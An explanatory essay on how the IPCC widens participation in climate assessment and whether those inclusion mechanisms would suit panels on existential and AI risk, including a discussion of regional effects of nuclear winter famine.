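# Do the Lessons of Inclusion in Climate Assessment Apply to Existential and AI Risk?

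## How does climate assessment bring in more countries, and why compare it with existential risk?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. The IPCC does no research of its own. Every five to seven years, its volunteer authors review the thousands of papers that climate scientists publish and tell governments what is known about causes, effects and possible responses, according to a January 2026 IPCC statement. This kind of review, in which appointed experts weigh existing research for policymakers, is usually called a scientific assessment.

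Scientists from North America and Western Europe wrote nearly all of the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, and developing countries complained. Over the following decades, the IPCC responded with rules for choosing participants, money for travel, help with the reading and several other measures. An inclusion mechanism is any rule or resource meant to widen participation in an assessment.

People who study much worse disasters, including ones that artificial intelligence might cause, have begun to treat the IPCC as a model. Some would copy its inclusion mechanisms too. Whether that makes sense depends on what each mechanism does and what problem in climate science it was meant to solve.

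### How an IPCC report is made

The IPCC's panel consists of governments, which meet in plenary about twice a year and decide by consensus. Each government names a focal point, usually an office in the environment ministry or the weather service. This office passes calls for experts to the country's researchers, sends nominations to the IPCC and collects the government's comments on drafts. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (Hannah Hughes, 2025), a paper for the designers of a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance, describes the rest of the structure. At the start of each cycle, the governments elect a bureau of experts to lead the work. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and how to adapt to them, and mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. A technical support unit of five to ten people keeps each group's authors on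 schedule. The central secretariat in Geneva has about 15 staff and no direct part in producing the assessments.

Each step from outline to finished report follows written procedures, as amended by the IPCC (2013). A scoping meeting drafts an outline, and governments agree on the outline, schedule and budget. Focal points and accredited observer organisations then nominate experts. The working group's bureau chooses among them and may add people it knows from their publications. Each chapter has coordinating lead authors who run it, lead authors who write it, and two to four review editors who check that the team has dealt properly with comments. For the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023, the IPCC picked 721 experts from 2,858 nominations, according to *Participant Diversity*, Adam Standring's study of how the panel selects its authors.

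Two rounds of review follow. Outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and governments and experts get at least eight weeks to comment on the second. Each government sends one combined set of comments. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies online.

The rules on sources will be hard to apply to AI and biosecurity. Authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutes if they check the quality themselves, but not blogs or private communications of results. They may use a document that is not publicly available only if they provide a copy, which any reviewer may then ask to see. The rules therefore have no category for evidence that authors may read but reviewers may not.

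At the end of an assessment, governments "accept" the long chapters as a whole, agreeing that the text is comprehensive and balanced without going through it sentence by sentence. But they "approve" the short summary for policymakers line by line. Member governments also control the timetable, and they sometimes fail to agree on one. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that their October meeting in Addis Ababa ended without a timetable for the seventh assessment, the sixth failure in a row. On 4 December they agreed a budget for 2027 and put the timetable off until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

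### Who gets a seat

The best-known inclusion mechanism is in the IPCC's selection criteria, which say that author teams "shall aim to reflect" a range of scientific views, a mix of new and experienced authors, a balance of men and women, and geographic representation. Only the geographic aim includes a number, "at least one and normally two or more" authors from developing countries. The bureau must then tell governments how far it met these aims. Standring notes that much of the balancing happens informally, when technical support units and observer organisations look for people to fill gaps in the nominations. Some countries also screen their own candidates before nominating them, and outsiders can find out little about how.

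A scientist from a developing country still has to show expertise. *IPCC Nominations April 2025* (2025), a set of answers for prospective authors of the seventh assessment, lists relevant peer-reviewed publications among the most important factors for such candidates. Regional or national assessments and Indigenous and local knowledge also count. By October 2025 the panel had appointed 664 authors for that assessment, over half of them from developing countries, according to a UN Environment Programme official's remarks in the IPCC's draft report of its Lima session (2026).

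Under a separate rule for regional chapters, the IPCC should make "every effort" to include experts from the region, and should bring in people from elsewhere when they have something essential to add. The assumption is that someone who works in West Africa will know the region's data, local studies and farming systems better than someone who does not.

Each IPCC working group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and Hughes describes the same split between the two coordinating lead authors of a chapter. The 2013 procedures do not require the split at the chapter level, so it seems to be more a custom than a rule. Co-chairs have not always had equal resources. The developed country's government pays for the technical support unit, and for most of the panel's history nearly all of the unit's staff worked at that country's co-chair's institution. More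 recently, the IPCC has tried harder to ensure that the co-chair from the developing country also gets support, and its central fund offers co-chairs 50,000 Swiss francs a year on request.

### What the money pays for

That central fund is the IPCC Trust Fund, which pays for developing-country delegates and authors to travel to meetings and for the translation of reports into the UN's official languages. According to the IPCC secretariat's *Cost implications of extending additional Trust Fund support* (2025), the fund covers 120 journeys to each session of the panel at a standard cost of 4,000 francs per journey, or 480,000 francs a session. This pays for one delegate per eligible country. Funding a second delegate from each country would double the cost. Funding the second delegate only at sessions that approve reports would still add 2.88 million francs between 2026 and 2029.

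Not every eligible country uses its funded trip. According to the IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026), the Lima session drew 224 delegates from 90 member countries, and the fund supported 78 participants, including secretariat staff and translators.

All of this depends on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments, and these have fallen. In a March 2026 fundraising paper, the IPCC (2026) put its 2025 spending at 6.9 million francs and its income at 3.8 million. If contributions stayed at that level and spending went on as planned, the fund would run out of money by the end of 2028. The paper's cheapest option is to hold every meeting online from 2027, which would keep the fund from running out but end the travel support that takes up most of its money.

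The panel can also bring in more countries through its choice of where to meet. A session in Lima or Addis Ababa gives the host government a reason to engage, and organisers can add talks and workshops for local researchers. Hughes thinks smaller expert meetings are especially good for finding and building regional expertise on one topic.

### Help with the work itself

Authors need access to the literature they assess, but journal subscriptions are expensive, and many universities in poorer countries lack them. For the IPCC's fourth assessment, published in 2007, the support unit of Working Group I persuaded several publishers to give authors free access. The plan was to extend this to all three working groups for the fifth, but Working Group III only set up a shared database and encouraged authors to share papers. For the sixth, the UN Environment Programme backed an IPCC library service.

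Authors are also short of time, because writing a chapter takes years of unpaid evening work. Coordinating lead authors in rich countries often have a research assistant to compile references, while their counterparts in poorer countries have none. In the fifth assessment, Working Groups II and III added chapter scientists, junior researchers who help a chapter team while learning how an assessment runs and who the main people in the field are. The IPCC has also been raising money for chapter scientists in the current cycle.

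Governments want the IPCC's scholarship programme to enlarge the pool of people who could one day serve as authors and reviewers. The IPCC started it with its money from the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, to support scientists from developing countries while they study climate change. The Prince Albert II of Monaco Foundation and the Cuomo Foundation have since become the main funders, and awards last two years. In the latest round, described in IPCC (2026), reviewers rated 98 applicants very good or excellent, and the secretariat and a science board cut the list to 41. The Cuomo Foundation then chose four scholars, the Monaco foundation provisionally chose ten, and the IPCC funded four more itself. Its four include a Tongan at the University of the South Pacific in Fiji and a Mozambican at a university in Brazil. With about 18 awards every two years, the programme will enlarge the pool slowly.

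### A say over every sentence

Unlike the other mechanisms, line-by-line approval gives power to governments rather than scientists. Delegates meet in plenary and agree on each sentence of the draft summary by consensus. Coordinating lead authors advise them on whether proposed wording is still consistent with the underlying chapters. The rules set aside five to seven working days for approving a synthesis report, which combines the findings of the three working groups.

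The procedure belongs on the list, even though nobody designed it mainly to help poor countries, because a delegate from a small island state formally has the same right to object as one from China or the United States, and a government that has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later. Hughes calls member governments co-producers of the reports for this reason. Using the right to object takes preparation, and the secretariat now holds briefings before plenaries on the agenda and how to take part in the discussion.

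### What existential risk is, and who studies it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term for any risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people but left civilisation able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Nuclear war, engineered diseases, very large volcanic eruptions and advanced AI are usually listed among these risks, and extreme climate change sometimes is too. Some writers use "global catastrophic" only for the collapse of civilisation or worse, which makes the two terms nearly the same.

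Data on where this research happens and who does it are poor. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of published frameworks of AI risks, provides one count, for AI alone. It recorded the country of each document's corresponding author, with 22 in the United States, 14 in the United Kingdom, 11 in China and 8 in Germany. Its data on affiliations indicate 73 documents in all, so these four countries account for about three quarters of them. India, Brazil, Iran and Singapore also appear, but no African country does. Industry supplied 15 of the documents, and the most common affiliation was Google DeepMind, with six.

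These numbers are weak evidence, because the frameworks cover AI risks of every kind, many of them far from catastrophic, and a corresponding author is only one of several authors. Regional labels can also mislead. Counts of authors often use "Global South" to mean Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia except Japan, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand. China's 11 documents count as southern under that definition, so a tally could look fairly balanced without including anyone from a low-income country. The repository can't be used to assess research on engineered pandemics or nuclear war. The best-known university centres for existential risk have been at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford, which fits the impression of a small field in a few rich places but does not measure how concentrated the field is.

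### Who wants an IPCC for these risks

The IPCC is now a common model for international scientific bodies. The founders of the UN's biodiversity platform, set up in 2012, modelled it on the IPCC, and negotiators working on a panel for chemicals and waste have looked to it too. Hughes points to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who in 2023 suggested a similar body to assess the benefits and harms of digital technology. The model seems to attract people because the IPCC's first report gave governments a shared account of the problem, and two years later they had a climate treaty.

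There is also a fairly detailed design for an intergovernmental panel on global catastrophic risks as a whole, under the UN General Assembly. Like climate assessment, it would use volunteer experts, reviews of existing literature and a summary that governments endorse line by line. It keeps the pairing rule almost unchanged, with one leader of each report from a developing economy and one from a developed one. The stated purpose is to include voices from every region, so that the panel neither favours some countries nor seems to.

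The proposed body would work differently from the IPCC. Its authors would report disagreement and unlikely outcomes instead of working towards consensus, and would make explicit policy recommendations. Delegates could vote remotely, with a month to decide on a new topic and two months to comment on a draft. A sentence would need the support of 90 per cent of delegates, which would speed up approval because no single government could block a text. But if all 195 IPCC members joined and voted, a sentence could pass over the objections of 19 of them, and many regional groups of small states have no more than 19 members. A critic of the plan also worried that an IPCC for catastrophes would attract the populist resentment of international experts that climate bodies already face.

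The organizers of two AI assessment efforts have already had to decide how much of the climate assessment model to keep. Governments commissioned the first, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UN General Assembly appointed the second, a 40-member scientific panel on AI, in February 2026.

### Three reasons to include more people

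People who favour broad panels often mix several arguments. Standring distinguishes two "logics" in the IPCC's own thinking. The substantive logic is that expertise depends partly on where and how a person works, so a more varied group will notice problems and solutions that a narrow one misses. The instrumental logic is that diversity makes the institution and its reports more credible, regardless of its effect on the text.

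The substantive logic for inclusion is that a broader group gets more right. This is the reason for the rule on regional chapters. But the logic can fail if everyone has the same data and training, because adding another nationality may then not make the result any more accurate.

The legitimacy reason is that governments and publics accept findings more readily when their own experts took part, which can be true even if a narrower group would get the science right. The IPCC's first chair relied on this reason when developing countries balked at the first report. The chair said that many of them did not trust assessments their scientists had no part in, and asked, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" A contributor whom Standring and a colleague interviewed said that half a dozen white European men could write a good report on any aspect of climate change, but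 it would have a fraction of the impact.

Standring offers capacity building as a way past the choice between the two logics. This adds a third reason for inclusion, which is that taking part builds skills and networks where they are scarce. Some of the people who run the selection already act on it. One of them said that bringing in somebody without the strongest publication record may help that person acquire one. Such an appointment would be questionable if knowledge were the only reason for inclusion. It makes sense as a way to build capacity, but it succeeds only if the assessment is still running when the newcomer has become an expert.

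The reasons provide a test of whether each mechanism would work outside climate science. A mechanism transfers if the reason it served still applies and the conditions it relied on still hold. For example, free journal access served the knowledge reason by letting authors everywhere read the same evidence, but it relied on that evidence being in journals. Where a company keeps the important results internal, authors still need access to the same evidence, but free journal access will not provide it.

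Existential and AI risk differ from climate change in four ways that could undermine a reason for inclusion or a condition it depends on. The catastrophes would be global, and most have never happened. Know-how for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose systems, is concentrated in a few firms and countries. Some of the evidence on biology and security is secret or restricted. AI also changes faster than the IPCC can write its reports.

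## What has inclusion achieved in climate assessment?

A scientist can be listed as an IPCC author and do little of the writing, or write a lot without changing the report's conclusions. The best data cover who is listed. Most of what is known about who does the work comes from participants who were unhappy with the process. Very few researchers have tried to measure whether wider participation changed the reports, their reception or later research.

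### More Southern authors, many from the richer South

The share of authors from the Global South has grown a good deal since 1990, and Standring puts it at a little over a third by the sixth assessment. For the seventh, Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that the roughly 660 authors came from 90 countries. Of these, 280 (42 per cent) work at institutions in the Global South, a record for a full set of assessment reports. By citizenship, the share is 50 per cent.

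The two numbers differ because researchers move between countries. Of the 59 authors who work in the United Kingdom, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens work outside India. Some people move the other way. Only five of the 13 authors at Saudi institutions are Saudi. Many older reports didn't give authors' citizenship, so only the workplace count can show a trend over the whole period.

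Which count matters depends on the reason for inclusion. Appointing a Kenyan hydrologist at a British university may bring in expert knowledge of Kenya's rivers, but it adds nothing to a department in Nairobi. People who choose IPCC authors face the same problem, and the panel's rules don't settle it. In *Back to basics for the IPCC*, Slade, Pathak and colleagues (2024), who all worked in the panel's technical support units, ask whether someone born in the North who lives and works in the South should count as Northern or Southern.

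The United States has 55 authors in the seventh assessment, down from 74 in the sixth, after the Trump administration told federal climate scientists to stop most IPCC work. The drop may have contributed to the record Southern share, but with 19 more Americans that share would still be about 41 per cent.

The distribution of authors within the South is a bigger problem. According to Standring, only 14 per cent of authors in the sixth assessment came from countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income. That group includes India, so the poorest countries' share must be smaller. Most of the Southern authors came from better-off countries such as China and Brazil, whose governments had lobbied for more seats. In the seventh assessment, Africa has about 70 authors and Europe has 200 or more. Roughly one in seven of the African authors works at the University of Cape Town.

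The number of countries has hardly changed either. Carbon Brief's *The gender, nationality and institution of IPCC AR6 scientists* found 90 nationalities among the sixth assessment's 721 authors. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, seems to accept the point. In an interview with African Arguments, *We're not quite there yet* (2024), he said that nearly two thirds of the bureau now came from developing countries, and that the priorities were the quality of participation and stopping a few countries from dominating their regions.

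*(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (Standring and Lidskog, 2021) found from the panel's records that the makeup of senior posts has changed more slowly than that of the teams as a whole. This matters because senior posts include the coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters.

### From the list to the work

About 120 of the 195 member governments attend a typical plenary, and about 40 actively participate in making decisions and approving documents, according to Hughes. Travel money helps governments attend but does much less to help them participate actively. Yulia Yamineva, a legal scholar who has studied the panel, told Hughes that inclusive access "does not necessarily and automatically" produce inclusive participation.

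Meetings that run late make this worse. Approval sessions often overrun, and delegates funded by the Trust Fund have had to leave before the end. *Chair Skea warns against excluding vulnerable nations from IPCC decisions* (Ligaiula, 2026) reported that this happened again in Addis Ababa in October 2026, when talks ran past the scheduled close and many delegates from vulnerable countries and small delegations went home. A small state's right to object to a sentence is of little use if its only delegate has left before the sentence comes up.

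There is a similar gap in nominations. For the fourth assessment, only half of developing-country focal points nominated any authors, compared with over 90 per cent of those in developed countries. These figures are about 20 years old, but Slade and colleagues write that many countries still nominate nobody. Some focal points lack the staff to circulate a call for experts. Scientists have also complained that their focal point doesn't know who they are, or prefers politically convenient candidates. Some scientists go through an international organisation or a developed country's focal point instead.

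Once appointed, Southern authors have had trouble getting the literature. The library service for the sixth assessment was supposed to solve this, but authors couldn't search it themselves and had to send requests to librarians. They had to wait for replies, and the library lacked many of the papers, so they asked Northern co-authors for copies. Internet access was another obstacle, especially when the pandemic moved meetings online. Julia Steinberger, an author from the University of Lausanne, told The Intercept, in *How Scientists From the “Global South” Are Sidelined at the IPCC*, that some researchers broke lockdown rules to reach an office with a working connection. Slade and colleagues point out that a year of broadband and software could often cost less than one flight, and they want the Trust Fund to pay for it.

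The fullest account of how authors treated each other is *Adverse Climate*, a peer-reviewed essay by Shobha Maharaj, a Trinidadian climate scientist, and 20 co-authors. Maharaj had an uncomfortable time in Working Group II, which covered impacts and adaptation in the sixth assessment, and asked dozens of fellow contributors about their experiences. The essay quotes more than 30 of them anonymously. They described skewed author selection, unequal power, a lack of respect and trust, visa problems and poor access to journals, according to Keating (2025) in *DeBriefed 5 December*. In the latest version, Maharaj and colleagues argue that the barriers also affected women, early-career scientists, non-native English speakers and people outside academia. They also say that chapter teams often accepted other forms of knowledge only after Western scientific methods had confirmed them.

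These accounts are good evidence that such things happened, but not of how often. The working group had about 260 authors, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. People with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, and Maharaj had no comparable interviews with Northern authors, some of whom presumably felt ignored too. But Slade and colleagues, who saw the process from the organisers' side, report several of the same barriers. Maharaj's *FAQs* on the essay says that it isn't an attack on the IPCC, and several people who wrote the essay are working on the seventh assessment. The IPCC has since held its first expert meeting on diversity and inclusion and recruited an officer to support Working Group II's authors.

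### Is it box-ticking?

The usual objection to quotas is that organisers will meet them and forget their purpose. Standring thinks this is a real danger once an institution values diversity mainly for the credibility it brings the institution. Differences of outlook are harder to count than gender or nationality.

A list of authors' countries can make a team look more varied than it is. In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016) used CVs to trace where the mitigation authors of the fifth assessment had studied and worked, and with whom they had published. More of them had trained at institutions in the United States and the United Kingdom than in any other country, including many whom the IPCC listed under other countries. But studying abroad doesn't determine what someone thinks, and a Ghanaian economist with a London doctorate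 may still ask different questions from a British one. In a blog post on the study, Corbera suggests that the shortage of Southern-trained scholars may be a structural problem that the IPCC cannot fix.

Slade and colleagues report that a minority of authors in the sixth assessment contributed little or nothing. The working groups could ask them to do more and then to step down, but with only four author meetings, there was often too little time to complete this process. Some bureau members also worried that governments would complain about balance if an author was removed. These authors mostly stayed listed on their chapters while other people did the work, and researchers who wanted those places never got them. Authors from any country can fail to deliver, but a rule that counts names gives organisers a reason to keep those who do.

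None of this is a strong argument against having a number. When the IPCC adopted its rule in 1993, it asked for only one developing-country lead author per chapter. The organisers now aim for an even split between developed and developing countries. A minimum of one can't explain a share of 42 or 50 per cent, although it may have started the search for candidates. The objection is stronger against treating the share as proof of success, which Maharaj also criticises.

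### Did the reports change?

*The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) is the best test of whether authors' nationality affects the text. It examines how authors handled governments' comments on the 2022 summary for policymakers on mitigation. Authors were more likely to accept a government's comment when someone on the section's team worked in that country. This held for both additions and deletions, and the changes were not only cosmetic.

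Crippa and Bayer think career incentives cause this favouritism. An academic who works in a country may want a place on its government's advisory bodies, or more public money for their own line of research. Direct pressure seems less likely, because authors who worked for governments didn't favour their employers' comments. Crippa and Bayer also surveyed 225 IPCC authors, asking them to judge comments randomly attributed to different governments, and found no favouritism.

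Crippa and Bayer attribute the null result to the experimental setting. Real authors decide in teams and can justify a choice by pointing to the underlying report, while the experiment made each choice personal and removed that justification. This is possible, but the original pattern may have a more innocent explanation. Governments may write better comments on subjects their own researchers know well, and may even ask those researchers for help. An experiment that holds the comment fixed and changes only the sender would then find no effect.

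Either way, a government seems to do better when people who work in its country are on the team. On this evidence, the 42 per cent count is a better guide to influence than the 50 per cent count, since Crippa and Bayer define nationality by workplace. Adding countries would share out the advantage more fairly. It might also improve the text if the advantage comes from better comments, but it would not make the text more accurate if the cause is favouritism.

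The subject matter of the reports has also changed. Earlier reports on impacts often mentioned poor countries but rarely in terms of equality or justice, which featured prominently in the 2022 report. TIME credited this change to the growing voice of people who already suffer from climate change. Inside Climate News' *Latest IPCC Report Marks Progress on Climate Justice* also noted the report's more diverse voices, but quoted an expert who pointed to a huge rise in public awareness of environmental justice since 2014. The 2022 team was reviewing a literature that had itself changed, so a less diverse team might have written much of the same material.

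Assessment authors can do little when the research they need doesn't exist, as the dispute over mitigation scenarios shows. These scenarios come from large computer models of the economy, energy and land use. According to The Intercept, eight institutions control the modelling, all in rich countries or the European Union. Yamina Saheb, an author of the sixth assessment, criticised projections in which floor space per person grows from about 60 square metres to 65 by 2050 in North America, and from just under 10 to just over 10 in Africa. The economic anthropologist Jason Hickel is confident that Southern researchers would produce fairer scenarios if they had the means.

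Hickel may well be right, but nobody can check this until such scenarios exist, and joining an IPCC chapter doesn't give someone a modelling team to produce them. Asked about the same complaint, Skea told African Arguments that the panel assesses published research and does no modelling of its own. A newcomer could also join a chapter without joining the inner circle of mitigation authors. CIPS's *Whose Views?*, a summary of the Corbera study, describes this circle as 20 to 30 people out of about 270, mostly from continental Europe, who regularly published together, mostly on large modelling projects.

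Authors sometimes get around the limit by writing a paper together to fill a gap in the literature and publishing it in time for the report to cite, as Hughes describes. This is easiest for those with time, data and willing co-authors.

On the knowledge reason for inclusion, there is moderate evidence that authors' workplaces affect the reports' wording, but only weak evidence that broader teams have changed the reports' subject matter. Whether broader teams have made the reports more accurate is largely untested. Accuracy may still have improved, and the case for local expertise on local impacts is strong even without a study of comment acceptance.

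### Do governments trust the reports more?

The classic argument that inclusion makes climate assessment legitimate is still the remark by Bert Bolin, the panel's first chair, that global credibility demands global representation. Slade and colleagues date the remark to when Bolin was asked to become chair, before the dispute over the first report. Whenever he made it, it deserves some weight as the judgement of someone who had to get suspicious governments to agree. Developing countries had reason to be suspicious, because they had asked from the start for climate change to be treated as a development issue, and the early panel framed it as a technical one.

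Later events fit Bolin's argument but don't prove it. Governments have kept accepting the reports, and the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of progress now uses them as the best available science. But over the same decades governments also had the power to approve every line of the summaries, and their acceptance may owe more to that power than to which countries the authors came from.

Governments seem able to accept a report without having their own nationals among its authors. The sixth assessment's authors had 90 nationalities, so about 100 member governments had no nationals among them, yet the reports still passed by consensus. A neighbour's scientists may be enough to reassure a small country. But consensus is a poor measure of trust, because only about 40 governments take an active part, and one that stays silent may be satisfied, badly prepared or absent.

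Having many authors from a country doesn't guarantee its government's support either. The United States had taken part for decades and had more authors than any other country in the sixth assessment, but after a change of government, its president pulled it out of an IPCC meeting in China in February 2025.

Hughes makes a better case for involving officials than for counting authors. Officials who review a draft have to learn the subject, consult other departments and settle their ministry's position, and they come to see the result as partly their own. This matters most in countries that have no national climate assessment and rely on the IPCC's, but many of these countries take little part in the reviews and plenaries. Inclusion plausibly makes assessments more legitimate, and experienced insiders believe it does, but the direct evidence is weak and doesn't separate the effect of diverse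 authors from the effect of government approval.

### Has taking part built skills?

Climate science in the Global South has grown since 1990. Standring attributes this partly to the IPCC's capacity building and partly to lobbying by large developing countries and the rapid growth of their research systems. It is hard to say how much each contributed. China and Brazil would probably have built strong climate research without the IPCC's help, and the countries that needed help most still have few authors.

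Individuals seem to benefit from taking part. In Crippa and Bayer's survey, almost two thirds of authors said greater visibility as an expert was one of their main reasons for joining, and 26 per cent mentioned future academic or political appointments. Maharaj had an unhappy time on one assessment but became a coordinating lead author on the next. But a scientist's career can advance without much benefit to their home country, especially if they then move to a university in the North.

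The work can also put people off. The working groups' co-chairs warned after the sixth assessment that a significant number of authors wouldn't take part again or recommend it to others. Some junior chapter scientists did as much work as lead authors but weren't named in the citation. Where the pool of contributors is small, the same people do the work each time. The policy research institute IIED (2026) reports that the few active Indigenous climate scholars are chronically overcommitted and lack dedicated funding.

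The IPCC has no formal mandate to build capacity and no dedicated budget for it, so the help has depended on what co-chairs and support units could arrange. The evidence that inclusion builds capacity is therefore mostly individual careers and a broad trend with several causes. The scholarship programme could provide better evidence because it turns down many applicants whom reviewers rated highly. The IPCC could follow these applicants and the scholars for ten years to see who was still doing climate research, and where.

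## Does regional expertise matter when the catastrophe would be global?

The IPCC's rule on regional experts makes sense for droughts and floods, because people in each region have watched them happen. A Bangladeshi hydrologist has decades of river records and knows which embankments failed in the last big flood. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about human extinction, because it has never happened. A report on it would have no regional chapters, since a disaster that killed everyone would have the same result everywhere. A panel drawn from many regions might still win more trust from governments or train more scientists, but regional knowledge, at least of the kind that helps in assessing floods, doesn't seem to be a reason to convene one.

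This argument is right for a few risks, but for most of the disasters researchers worry about, it leaves out the period between the initial cause and the final deaths, when a great deal depends on where people live.

### Physics and floods

Some of the IPCC's subject matter is global too, which allows a rough test. Working Group I assesses, for example, how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and the answer is the same for everyone. Working Group II assesses how warming affects harvests, coasts and cities. Tandon found that in the seventh assessment, Working Group II has the highest share of authors at Global South institutions and Working Group I has the lowest. So the IPCC seems to include a larger share of authors from these institutions where local knowledge is more useful.

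Money could also explain this pattern. Global climate models need supercomputers and large permanent teams, while a few researchers with little funding can survey a district's farmers about how they coped with a drought. Southern scientists would then be scarcest in the physical science group even if local knowledge were no help.

Something besides local knowledge may affect who becomes an author in each working group. Just under 52 per cent of Working Group II's authors are women, compared with 46 per cent across all three groups. Women presumably don't have more local knowledge than men, so the difference probably comes from who works in each discipline or how each group's leaders choose authors. The same could be true of differences in nationality.

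CGIAR, an international network of research centres that includes institutes for water management and tropical agriculture, has 13 authors in the seventh assessment, the most of any institution. It studies local subjects, but it also has international backing that few African universities can match, so either could explain its success. Comparing authors on monsoons with authors on cloud physics within one working group would separate the two explanations better than comparing whole groups does.

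If few scientists from the Global South work on nuclear winter because the subject has no regional content, a panel on catastrophes loses little by leaving them out. But if the reason is a lack of funding, their small number isn't evidence of what they could add.

The IPCC has little experience with catastrophic risk to draw on. Benjamin Preston, a coordinating lead author of the fifth and sixth assessments, complained about this in *IPCC's Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk*, published in Modern Diplomacy. He wrote that authors used "catastrophic" and "existential" sparingly across the sixth assessment's more than 10,000 pages, and that the IPCC has never defined either kind of risk.

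### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Disaster researchers have a standard way of separating the global parts of a risk from the local ones. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply it to existential risk:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that make a society more likely to succumb, and exposure is where the hazard meets those weaknesses. In an earthquake, the shaking is the hazard, badly built houses are a vulnerability, and a town is exposed if it stands in an earthquake zone.

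Nobody has units for these three terms, so the equation is a way of organising ideas rather than a calculation, but the multiplication is still useful. If a hazard is so large that every society is completely vulnerable and exposed, the second and third terms are at their maximum everywhere, and only the hazard is left to study. Liu and colleagues accept this for a small set of cases, such as a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes this part of space uninhabitable, and the argument about Lagos and Lyon holds for those cases.

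Liu and colleagues think that research on existential risk has concentrated too much on hazards. Many of the weaknesses they list differ between countries, such as poor crisis management, distrust of the authorities, customs that help a disease to spread and diets that depend on a few staple crops. In a severe pandemic, the virus might be the same everywhere, but countries would differ in how many hospital beds they had, whether people believed the health ministry and who took over if half the cabinet fell ill. A foreign epidemiologist can model the virus but would struggle to judge these differences.

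*Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, gives more weight to the global side. It divides a catastrophe into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. An asteroid strike becomes a global catastrophe if nobody can deflect the asteroid, the dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight, and people can't overcome the resulting harvest failures. The paper points out that a regional crop failure alone would fall far short of a global catastrophe. Someone who knows only one region's crops will therefore miss the mechanism that makes the event global.

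The same scheme also makes regional work look more worthwhile. Asteroid strikes, very large eruptions and nuclear wars could all block sunlight and cause famine, so a plan to feed a country without normal sunlight would be useful after any of them. Avin and colleagues suggest using their categories as an index of the academic disciplines a panel needs "at the table". An organiser could do the same for regions, by asking how food, health or government would fail in each one.

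The UN's disaster office has taken up a similar idea. In 2023 it published a report on hazards that could cause global or existential catastrophes when combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures, according to *What could go wrong?*, a survey of attempts to list possible crises.

### Who would starve after a nuclear war

Nuclear winter is the best test of how much of a global catastrophe stays regional, because researchers have modelled it country by country. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a review of the field, notes that the effects on food would reach beyond the countries at war and even beyond their hemisphere.

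The best-known estimates come from a 2022 modelling study by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and nine colleagues. They considered six possible amounts of soot, from 5 million tonnes after a war between India and Pakistan to 150 million tonnes after a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. A climate model estimated how the soot would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight. A crop model then estimated harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and a fishery model estimated the catch at sea. For each country, the researchers added up the calories available in the second year, after people had eaten their stored food, assuming that all international food trade had stopped.

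With the least soot, the world's crop calories fell by 7 per cent on average over the first five years. The researchers estimated that the bombs would kill 27 million people and that 255 million of the 6.7 billion people in the model would be without food at the end of the second year. With the most soot, crop calories fell by about 90 per cent within three or four years. The bombs would kill an estimated 360 million people, and 5.3 billion would be without food at the end of the second year.

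The table gives the change in food calories for some of the countries with nuclear weapons, assuming that farmers go on keeping livestock.

| Country | 47 million tonnes of soot | 150 million tonnes of soot |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | −99% | −100% |
| United States | −86% | −99% |
| United Kingdom | −72% | −89% |
| France | −29% | −98% |
| India | −22% | −67% |

These figures leave out damage from the weapons, so India's real losses after a war with Pakistan would be worse. They show that differences between countries shrink as the hazard grows, as the argument about extinction would predict, but some remain even at 150 million tonnes. Most countries would have too little food to keep even people at rest alive, while Australia would have enough because its wheat would grow almost as well as before, or better.

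Local experts could improve parts of the model. Xia and colleagues assumed that every crop they hadn't simulated would decline by the average for the four they had. This is reasonable for estimating a world total, but not for a country where people eat mostly cassava, or for Ethiopia, where teff is a staple. Their food data were national, so they couldn't tell which provinces would run out of food first. None of the ten authors worked in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Xia has acknowledged the simplifications, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*.

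The most important assumption may be about trade. In the model, even without a war, only about 95 per cent of the world's people could be fed if every country had to eat what it grew. Countries in Africa and the Middle East that import much of their food would suffer badly if exporters stopped selling. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) modelled 150 million tonnes of soot with and without trade, and concluded that continued trade and changes in food production could reduce the famine. How a country would fare therefore depends partly on which neighbours would keep selling to it, and people who work in the region are likely to know more about that than crop modellers do.

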